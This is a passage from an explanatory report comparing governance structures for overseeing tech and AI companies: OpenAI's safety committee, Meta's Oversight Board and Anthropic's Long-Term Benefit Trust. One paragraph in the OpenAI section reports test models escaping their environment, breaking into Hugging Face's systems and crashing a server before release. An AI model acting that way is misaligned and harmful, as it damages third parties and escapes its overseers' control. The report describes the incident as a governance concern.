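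In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release. Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. All the committee's members are directors of the nonprofit. The Verge compared the committee to Meta's Oversight Board, but pointed out that nobody on that board is also a Meta director.

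The committee is both powerful and easy to change. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors in office could create a committee and choose any method of appointing and removing its members. The bylaws set no term for committee seats. If enough directors agreed, they could therefore remove a colleague from the committee alone or from both the committee and the board. The committee's powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

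The committee has used those powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had held up a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring that includes Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when the delays happened or why.

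### What Delaware and California required

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

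OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from Delaware and California, keeping the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 the two states' attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

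Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the California agreement describes only the appointment power as "sole", so others may be able to remove a director too. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. It keeps this control as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

The committee must remain part of the Foundation. By contract, the company must give it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors decide safety matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

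The committee's chair, Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the same information as the company's directors. At least one other Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. The rest may serve on both boards if they attend annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

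OpenAI also owes California notice of certain changes.

| Change | What California receives |
|---|---|
| The Foundation agrees to end its sole right to appoint company directors | At least 21 days' notice |
| The committee's authority changes materially | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| The contract behind the committee's approval right changes materially | A prompt copy of the amendment |
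| The committee's chair or another member is replaced | No notice listed |

Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a new chair. But neither Delaware nor California obtained a fixed term for Kolter or limits on removing him. The California agreement names him only as the chair at the time of the restructuring. If the 2016 rules on committees still apply, a majority of the Foundation's board could have replaced him at any time after that.

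The conditions limit who can succeed Kolter as chair, because his successor must also stay off the company's board. One other director has met that requirement since September 2026. If he became chair and Kolter left the board, OpenAI would need another director who serves only the Foundation.

The promises are enforceable. Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

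### Nine people on both boards

The second director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the states' deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and the committee and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Two months earlier, OpenAI had added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards.

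The Foundation now has eleven directors, and all except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. With everyone present, a majority is six, so the two need votes from four of the other nine to pass anything. To remove a company director, they would need those four to vote against a fellow member of the company's board, or against themselves.

Company directors may also hold a majority on the committee. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five sit on the company's board. The states' conditions allow this because they bar only the committee's chair from serving on both boards.

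Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. According to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, summarised in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The company's board currently has eight non-employee directors, so a dismissal would need six votes, and three directors could prevent it.

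The new threshold would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him and would have met it without Sutskever. It protects him now because the group of outside directors is larger and was formed after his return. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo remains. The Foundation could still get around the rule by replacing company directors until six were willing to dismiss him, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

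### How secure the committee is

It can be argued that the states have made the committee more secure, because until October 2025 the nonprofit's board could have voted to take away its power to halt a release and told nobody. Now the board would have to warn at least one attorney general, who could go to court. The committee already had that power, and Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed what it could do (Fortune, 2025). Even the critics, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

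Christiano's appointment supports this reading too. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. It adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A board that wanted a docile committee could have chosen an easier candidate. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as the minimum that the agreement required and suggests it may have been a public-relations move after a summer of safety incidents.

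A sceptical reading is that the conditions protect the committee's powers but leave its members dependent on colleagues with other loyalties. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays weakens that argument. But he also testified that nobody had pushed back against the committee, so it has apparently not had to resist pressure from management.

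Overlapping directors might be less willing to support it if that happened. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who also sit on the company's board, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors serving just before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer, and Taylor runs a business that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

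The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. The California agreement obliges the company to lend the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. This would be a strong right if the board insisted on it. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

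The lack of staff matters most when something goes wrong before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew. The committee's power to stop a release did not help, because the models did the damage before their release. The committee also has authority over development, but as a part-time body it can use that authority only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

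OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the incident, and California's attorney general has opened his own. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation. The company's stated reason was a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three addressed a public letter to the committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a leak to the press and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Employees like these are the committee's best source of information, whoever is right about the dismissals, and none of the states' conditions protects their jobs.

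A stock-market listing would also test the arrangement. OpenAI took a first step towards one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). With limited exceptions, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that carry a vote on directors, so new investors might have no say over the board, just like Microsoft and the employees in 2023.

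## Meta's Oversight Board

According to Meta's *oversight board facts*, current and former Meta employees and employees' spouses cannot join the Oversight Board, and Meta cannot fire a member.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says the company did so because people inside it had accepted that executives should not make the most consequential decisions about users' posts on their own. The board hears appeals from users and cases that Meta refers to it, and its decisions on whether a post stays up are binding. It also recommends changes to Meta's content policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

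The board has no authority over how Meta builds or releases AI models. But it has published its main governing documents and has clashed with Meta in public, so readers can compare its rules with what happened. Some of its members now recommend that AI developers adopt a similar design.

### From Meta's money to a member's seat

In October 2019 Facebook set up a purpose trust in Delaware. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which signs contracts with the board's members, pays them and employs their staff. A financial firm, the "corporate trustee", holds the money. A small group of individual trustees makes most of the decisions. The trust agreement attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) lets Meta appoint these individual trustees, who automatically become managers of the company.

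The Oversight Board proposes its own new members. Under its June 2025 bylaws, a membership committee interviews candidates and the full board votes on each one. The trustees, whom Meta chooses, then have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority.

Meta had much more influence over who the founding members were. It picked the first co-chairs itself and the other members jointly with them. It withdrew from selection in 2023, once the founding members had finished their first terms.

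The co-chairs have since gained some influence over the trustees' side of the organisation. Under the LLC agreement as amended in August 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023), co-chairs could attend the managers' meetings but not vote, and any manager could ask them to leave. Under the 2025 bylaws, each co-chair is a "special manager" who helps set the budget and hire or dismiss the executive director, but only the trustees can appoint or remove members.

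### Members' terms, renewal and removal

Members serve three-year terms, and nobody can serve more than nine years in total, with or without a break.

Renewal is close to automatic. Twice a year the membership committee lists the eligible members who want another term, and the trustees approve everyone who has fulfilled their contractual duties, including deciding cases, attending meetings and meeting deadlines. Members don't have to please anyone with their votes to be renewed. In practice this is close to a single nine-year term with two performance checks. It removes most of the influence that renewable terms usually give an appointer, although the trustees still judge whether members have done their duties.

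A member can lose her seat early only for violating the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Two-thirds of the other members can vote to remove her if the trustees agree. The trustees can also act alone, on a complaint or on their own initiative. The bylaws require the trustees, as managers, to get the consent of the individual trustees, who are the same people.

One of the protection's two weak points is the 2023 LLC agreement, which lets the trustees end a member's contract, or refuse her another term, if she has failed in any of her responsibilities. That could cover late work as well as misconduct. The agreement overrides the bylaws if they conflict, but it also directs the trustees to be guided by the bylaws, so a member dismissed for lateness would have an argument against her dismissal. The August 2023 text doesn't mention the special managers, so the trustees have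 probably amended it since.

The code of conduct is another weak point. The trustees can rewrite most of it without a vote of the board, so they partly control the grounds on which they can remove board members. They could not use this power to punish members for a ruling, because the charter forbids removal over content decisions, and a majority of the board, the trustees and Meta must all agree to change the charter.

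Co-chairs have less protection, because the managers can remove them from the post without any listed ground. A removed co-chair would remain an ordinary member but lose her part in running the organisation and in deciding which urgent cases the board accepts. The board has three to five co-chairs, each limited to two three-year terms, with the second terms staggered so that they don't all leave at once.

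Members of the case selection and membership committees rotate every year unless the co-chairs set a different term. The co-chairs also take turns leading the membership committee. Rotation makes it hard for one person to control which cases the board hears or who joins it. The co-chairs can stagger the changes on the case selection committee so that some experienced members remain. A majority of the full board can overrule that committee.

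### Who can change the rules

Terms and removal rules protect members only if other people cannot rewrite them. The bylaws divide the power to amend them article by article.

| Rules | Who amends them | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Trustees, Meta and the board together | Nobody else, unless the change adds to a trustee's or manager's duties |
| Article 1: members and case review | Two-thirds of the board | The trustees, and Meta for changes to case review |
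| Article 2: Meta's commitments | Meta, after consulting the board and trustees | The trustees, and two-thirds of the board if it would lose an existing power |
| Article 3: how users appeal | Meta, after consulting the board and trustees | The trustees |
| Article 4: the trust and the LLC | The trustees | Meta and the corporate trustee |
| Article 5: amendments | The trustees, after consulting the board and Meta | Meta, if it would lose an existing power |
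| Code of conduct | The trustees | Meta, for rules on conflicts of interest, disqualification and contact with governments |

Meta cannot shorten members' terms. The terms are set in Article 1, which the board amends with the trustees' agreement, and the charter separately fixes the three-year term and the maximum of three terms. Meta also cannot take a power away from the board under Article 2 unless two-thirds of the members agree.

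Article 5 is less balanced, because the trustees need Meta's agreement to change the amendment rules in a way that takes a power from Meta, but only have to consult the board if the change takes a power from the board. The trustees could therefore try to remove the board's control over Article 1, although nobody has reported such an attempt, and the protections in the charter would remain in place.

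### The founders' shared deadline

The Oversight Board (2023) promises in its charter that appointments "will be staggered over a three-year period", but Facebook named the first 20 members together in 2020. The appointments could still count as staggered if the plan was for the board to grow to 40 members, with the second half joining later. The first 20 would then have made up no more than half of a full board.

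In 2023 the Oversight Board announced that it would operate with 26 members and that 17 of its founding members had started second terms on 1 April. If the board had reached 26, those 17 would have filled about two-thirds of the seats, and their terms would all have expired on the same date.

The founding members' second terms ended on 31 March 2026. Founders who stayed for a third term will reach the nine-year limit together at the end of March 2029. At least two of the original 20, Ronaldo Lemos and Nic Suzor, were still members in July 2026, when the Oversight Board (2026) reported 20 members in total. If ten of those 20 members were founders and all ten left in 2029 without being replaced, the board would have ten members, one below the charter's minimum of 11.

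The board has time to prevent this. Its charter allows 11 to 40 members, so it can appoint newcomers before the founders leave, and the founders can train them. An overseer with a fixed number of seats would have to wait for one to open. But to recruit early, the board needs the trustees' approval and money for the extra salaries.

### What happens to a case when a term ends

The bylaws' articles on membership contain no holdover clause for members. A member whose term expires without renewal therefore has no stated right to stay until a successor arrives, even if she is in the middle of a case.

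A panel of five members decides each standard case, and all five must take part and vote. If a panellist cannot meet at the appointed time, the board must reschedule the discussion or replace her. This rule does not mention expired terms, but it would also let another member take over from a panellist whose term has expired. Every panel must include a member from the region that the post mainly affects, so a panel's only member from that region is the hardest to replace.

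The absence of holdover does little damage to continuity because any member can usually take over from another, and the board aims to finish a standard case within 90 days of announcing it. Members can also time their departures. They must give 60 days' notice before resigning, and Maina Kiai, a founding member who announced in 2023 that he was leaving, agreed to keep working until the summer.

The members also avoid the main danger of holdover, which is being replaced immediately after an unwelcome vote. But if the trustees rejected every new candidate, the nine-year limit would gradually empty the board without anyone dismissing a member.

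### Trustees with weaker protection

Meta can replace the trustees more easily. Under section 6.2 of the Oversight Board's trust agreement, an individual trustee first serves for two years, and during the next six months Meta can direct her to resign "with or without cause". If it doesn't, she begins a three-year term, and Meta has the same power around the end of that term and every later one. The number of terms is unlimited.

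A trustee thus keeps her position if Meta does nothing. But Meta doesn't need a reason to end her service at these points, and the post pays $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. Each trustee reaches such a point at least every three years, so Meta could replace the whole group in roughly that time. There is no public sign that it has ever told a trustee to resign.

Between those points, Meta can remove a trustee only in particular circumstances, such as when somebody has filed a formal complaint with the police or a similar authority accusing her of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain other wrongdoing. Nobody has to prove the accusation. The corporate trustee can also remove an individual trustee at any time, without cause, if the other individual trustees agree.

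Meta might also gain influence by adding trustees. The 2023 trust agreement allows up to eleven and lets Meta fill vacancies at any time. Six trustees were serving in August 2023, so Meta could have added five, one short of a majority. If one of the six had left first, Meta could have added six and immediately outnumbered the remaining five. The 2025 bylaws set the maximum at six, which would prevent this, but the trust agreement prevails if the two still differ.

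The rules on vacancies are much better. If a resignation would leave fewer than three individual trustees, it takes effect only when a successor accepts the job. This holdover rule applies even when Meta has directed the resignation. If Meta has not appointed a successor after 90 days, the corporate trustee can choose one, or a serving trustee can ask a court to do it. Meta therefore cannot disable the trust by leaving places empty. As managers of the LLC, the trustees also hold office until their successors qualify.

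The trust agreement makes protecting members' independent judgement a "vital role" of the trustees, who also have a legal duty to pursue the trust's purpose. A trustee who helped Meta punish the board would risk breaching that duty. She could more easily take a less visible step, such as approving a smaller budget or rejecting an outspoken candidate, because the bylaws don't require her to explain a rejection.

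### The dispute of January 2025

In 2023, 17 founding members began a second term without any involvement from Meta, after spending their first terms making binding decisions about its platforms. This early test is good evidence that the renewal rule worked, although Meta and the board were on fairly good terms at the time.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He had not consulted the board. One of its co-chairs called the changes a "surprise", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

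Axon broke a promise when it bypassed its ethics board over Taser drones, but Meta had made no such promise. The charter lets the board attach recommendations to its cases and give a general opinion on policy if Meta asks for one, but it doesn't oblige Meta to ask. The board therefore had no control over the most important change to the rules it applies, and greater job security for its members wouldn't have given it any.

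In February the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups, called on the board's members to resign together. It argued that this would increase public pressure on Meta and show that the board had "no real power". Members of Congress had also written to Zuckerberg, saying that Meta's conduct made the board "toothless".

The co-chairs replied that the board was investigating how the changes affected its current cases and that it would issue binding decisions and make recommendations that Meta had to answer. Paolo Carozza, a member who later became a co-chair, told Engadget that the board was already working on the rewritten hateful conduct policy.

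The board's first public statements were mild, but in April 2025 it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It also pointed out that Meta had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights.

Meta kept the new policies, but the members did not resign en masse, and no member is known to have lost a seat over the criticism. They had more to lose by leaving than Axon's advisers did, because they could still overrule Meta on individual posts.

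Members who stayed also had to judge posts under rules that Meta had just rewritten. The charter requires the board to decide whether Meta's decisions fit the company's own content policies and values, paying particular attention to human-rights norms on free expression. Those norms give members an outside standard for criticising a policy, but not the power to repeal it.

### A smaller board with two years of funding

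The board has about half of the 40 members it once expected. It made the first cut itself in 2023, when it told Meta that 26 members could decide cases more efficiently than 40 and would still be enough to cover illness. It had 21 members in April 2025 and 20 in July 2026. The board has not said publicly why it fell so far below 26. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which summarises Engadget's reporting, refers to "dwindling investment", but that doesn't establish that a lack of money caused the vacancies.

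Meta has given the board more than $280 million since its creation, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added enough to keep the board running through 2028, though neither side disclosed the amount. Tolomia cites an Engadget report that Meta had transferred only half of a reduced sum for 2028 while it discussed the board's future with the organisation.

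Money that reaches the trust is fairly safe. Meta cannot revoke the gift, and it can exchange the trust's assets only for others of equal value. If the trustees decided that the trust could no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money would go to organisations that protect free expression, so closing the board early would save Meta only what it had not yet paid.

The trust agreement leaves any further contribution to Meta's "sole and absolute discretion". Without Meta's consent, the trustees can invest the money only in a US government money-market fund. Even if they could invest freely, they would struggle to make the board self-supporting. At a return of 4 per cent, an endowment would need $750 million to produce $30 million a year, far more than Meta has contributed in total.

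Members have less security than their terms suggest because the board's funding is assured only to the end of 2028. A founder who began a third term in April 2026 can stay until the end of March 2029, three months beyond that. The founders share that deadline, so the board may have to recruit their successors before it knows whether it can pay them. Someone who joined in December 2026 would have a three-year term but only about two years of assured funding.

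Other clients could give the board a second source of income and would improve its credibility, since it would no longer depend on one company. In April 2026 Engadget reported, in *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, that the board had taken steps towards working formally with other companies but that Meta had so far declined to proceed. A board spokesperson said in May that the organisation was in "meaningful discussions" with Meta and that nobody had decided anything about its future.

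The governing documents limit what work the board can do for other companies without Meta's consent. The trust's stated purpose has covered "one or more online platforms" since August 2023, and US donors other than Meta can already give it money. But the charter covers only Meta's services, and nobody can amend it without Meta's agreement. The trustees also need Meta's consent to form a new company for outside work. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers would count as content on an online platform.

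The board does not seem to need Meta's consent to publish research. In July 2026 it released a report on several companies' AI models, though it cannot bind other developers. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the report as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta.

### Do secure seats matter if the company controls the money?

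Critics see the board's independence as largely an appearance. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, says the board "exists at the whim of its creator" and contends that its rulings technically bind nobody. The charter and bylaws call the decisions binding, but in the trust agreement, which outranks both, Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them.

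On this view, secure seats shift the pressure from individual members to the group. Meta cannot threaten one member with dismissal, but it can let the whole board's funding run out, and a member who cares about the institution may soften a decision to help it survive. Co-chairs are especially exposed because they take part in budgeting and in talks about the board's future. The effect would be hard to detect. When Meta promised the extra money in May 2026, Carozza praised the company in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* for accepting scrutiny that others had not. That may have been ordinary courtesy to a funder, but an overseer with guaranteed income would have had no reason to offer it.

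A limited scope can weaken even a secure overseer that keeps all its powers. The bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp and several other services unless Meta decides to include them. Meta needs the members' consent to reduce their existing powers, but it doesn't have to add new ones when its products change. Carozza wrote that AI is transforming how companies produce and govern content. As that happens, a board with a fixed remit could miss a growing share of what matters.

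The board's defenders can point to its record of more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025 and that the board helps it with some of its most complex decisions.

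The board has real influence, but the percentage probably overstates it. A small clarification and a major reform each count as one recommendation. The figure also excludes decisions on which Meta never sought the board's advice, including those of January 2025. The board rules on a tiny fraction of the millions of appeals users submit, and its rulings can take months.

Board members still had more secure seats than members of most company councils. Meta would find it much harder to silence the Oversight Board overnight than Google found it to end its AI council, because members have contracts, the trust already holds their funding, and Meta cannot dismiss them directly. In April 2025 they used that security to criticise the company's main policy change, and Meta gave them more money the following year. The board survived its criticism, but it may still have faced consequences, since the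 new money was limited and came with no public promise beyond 2028.

Tenure therefore protects members until their term ends or the organisation runs out of money, whichever comes first. A company could ensure that funding lasts as long as a member's term by always keeping at least one full term's funding in the trust. A board with three-year terms and a budget of $30 million a year would need a reserve of $90 million, with another $30 million due every year. If the company missed a payment, members would have three years' warning and could continue to decide cases during that time, and the public would know that the company had stopped paying.

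A reserve would not settle what the overseer can review. That would require either a right to examine new products or an independent way to resolve disputes about its remit. The overseer would also need a right to advise before major policy changes take effect. Otherwise, the company could stop consulting it about the most important decisions, even while members' seats remained secure and well funded.

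### The board's case to AI companies

In 2026 the board and its members began to argue publicly that AI developers need similar overseers. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a board member to assess what independent oversight of advanced AI would require. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

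*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), published in July by two other members, recommends that an overseer control its own membership and that members serve fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. It also recommends irrevocable funding, members from around the world and published reasons for decisions. The company would have to comply with binding decisions and respond publicly to advice.

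They have an interest in the argument, since the board wants to work with AI companies. They acknowledge that the board is "a work in progress" and that content moderation differs from AI governance. The difference affects membership as well as expertise. A panel can take 90 days over a Facebook post, but a developer may want to release a model sooner, so an AI overseer might need more full-time members and a faster way to replace anyone who is unavailable.

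The Oversight Board only partly follows the advice itself. Its members control recruitment, but the trustees can veto their choices. Members can be removed only for cause, while Meta can replace the trustees without cause at set intervals. The founding members all started at the same time. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms of the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Meta can tell an Oversight Board trustee to resign after two years.

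They also propose that overseers apply standards that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience. Meta's community standards are an odd example, because Meta changed them itself in January 2025. International human-rights law, their other example, is more convincing because Meta cannot rewrite it. It is less clear how that law would help an overseer decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

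Irrevocable funding prevents a company from taking back money after a decision it dislikes, but does not oblige it to give more. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify how many years of funding a company should provide in advance. They want the overseer's remit to adapt as the company changes, but do not say who would decide when to widen it. Meta makes the final decision on how far ahead to fund the Oversight Board and when to widen its remit.

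## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation that first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The trust has no claim on the company's profits, but it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors.

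The trust and Anthropic's board each need membership rules. The trustees elect one another to one-year terms. The directors, who supervise Anthropic's chief executive, are chosen by either the trustees or the shareholders. A member can leave either body without changing the membership of the other.

### What trustees can do

Anthropic explained the trust's design in 2023. It is a purpose trust with five seats, and it shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the plan.

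The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors, which they do through Class T stock that Anthropic created for the trust when it closed a funding round in 2023. They do not decide when Anthropic releases a model or what Claude may say. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's share prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

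Trustees also advise Anthropic, which must notify them of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party and transferring a majority of the shares.

Reports differ on whether the trustees can stop such an action. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 explanation mentions only a right to notice. The two accounts are consistent if the trustees block decisions indirectly, by learning of a plan early enough to ask the directors they elected to vote against it. That works only if those directors agree and have enough votes.

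### Nine trustees for five seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors, though Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Global health charity | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 | |
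| Kanika Bahl | Global health charity | 2023 | About January 2026 | Unclear |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | About January 2026 | Unclear |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | National security think tank | June 2025 | Serving in October 2026 | |
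| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | By October 2026 | Unclear |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Serving in October 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics, Harvard | October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 | |

Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment included farewells from departing trustees, who by elimination must have been Bahl and Robinson. Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, says that Bernanke joined in June. Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, so he served for about nine months at most.

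Shah is the only founding trustee still serving. Christiano, the only founding trustee who worked mainly on technical AI safety, now sits on the board of OpenAI, a competitor.

The trustees have been slow to fill empty seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical blog post from May 2024, notes that nobody had yet replaced Matheny or Christiano. The first replacement, Fontaine, came about 18 months after Matheny left. By then the trust had spent 14 months with three members. Unless departing trustees overlapped with their successors, its five seats have not all been filled since December 2023. Based on the dates in the table, an average of about 30 per cent of seats were empty between then and October 2026.

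The trust elected two directors while it had only three trustees, so three were enough to act. But a trust that small is fragile. When one of the three came up for another term, at most two colleagues could judge her work, and a single resignation would have left two people to choose all the other trustees.

The vacancies are hard to excuse, because the trustees elect new trustees themselves and do not have to wait for an outside appointer. They may have been careful, since they needed people with relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The best-qualified candidates often have jobs that create conflicts, and Matheny and Christiano both left because of other work.

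### A majority that lasted less than seven weeks

Anthropic planned to increase the trust's power over the board in steps, as the company passed certain dates and funding levels. It promised that the trust would in any event elect a majority of the directors within four years, by 2027.

At first, outsiders found it hard to tell whether the trust had elected anyone to Anthropic's board, and the May 2024 blog post asked the company to disclose this. By the end of that month, the author had added an update welcoming the trust's appointment of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that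 the trust must have.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. The board then had seven directors, four of them appointed by the trust. Trust appointees had become a majority about a year before the deadline.

Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

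Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. For example, if the three directors from the trust had disagreed with the other three over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei could have decided the question. He probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

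The trust therefore formally met its timetable but still spent most of 2026 without a working majority. It had the sole right to elect a fourth director throughout that time. A rule requiring the trustees to fill a vacancy within a set period, such as 90 days, would have protected their influence better than adding a year to their own terms.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq on 26 October 2026 and became a public company on 19 November. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

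| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
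| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which gives them control of elections for the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust's Class T shares have no vote on general matters, but they elect the other four directors, a majority of the board. Together, the founders and the trustees can fill every seat.

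The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported before the offering that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new power. That power is unusually durable because new share sales cannot dilute it and, by Lichtenberg's calculation, the founders could each give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

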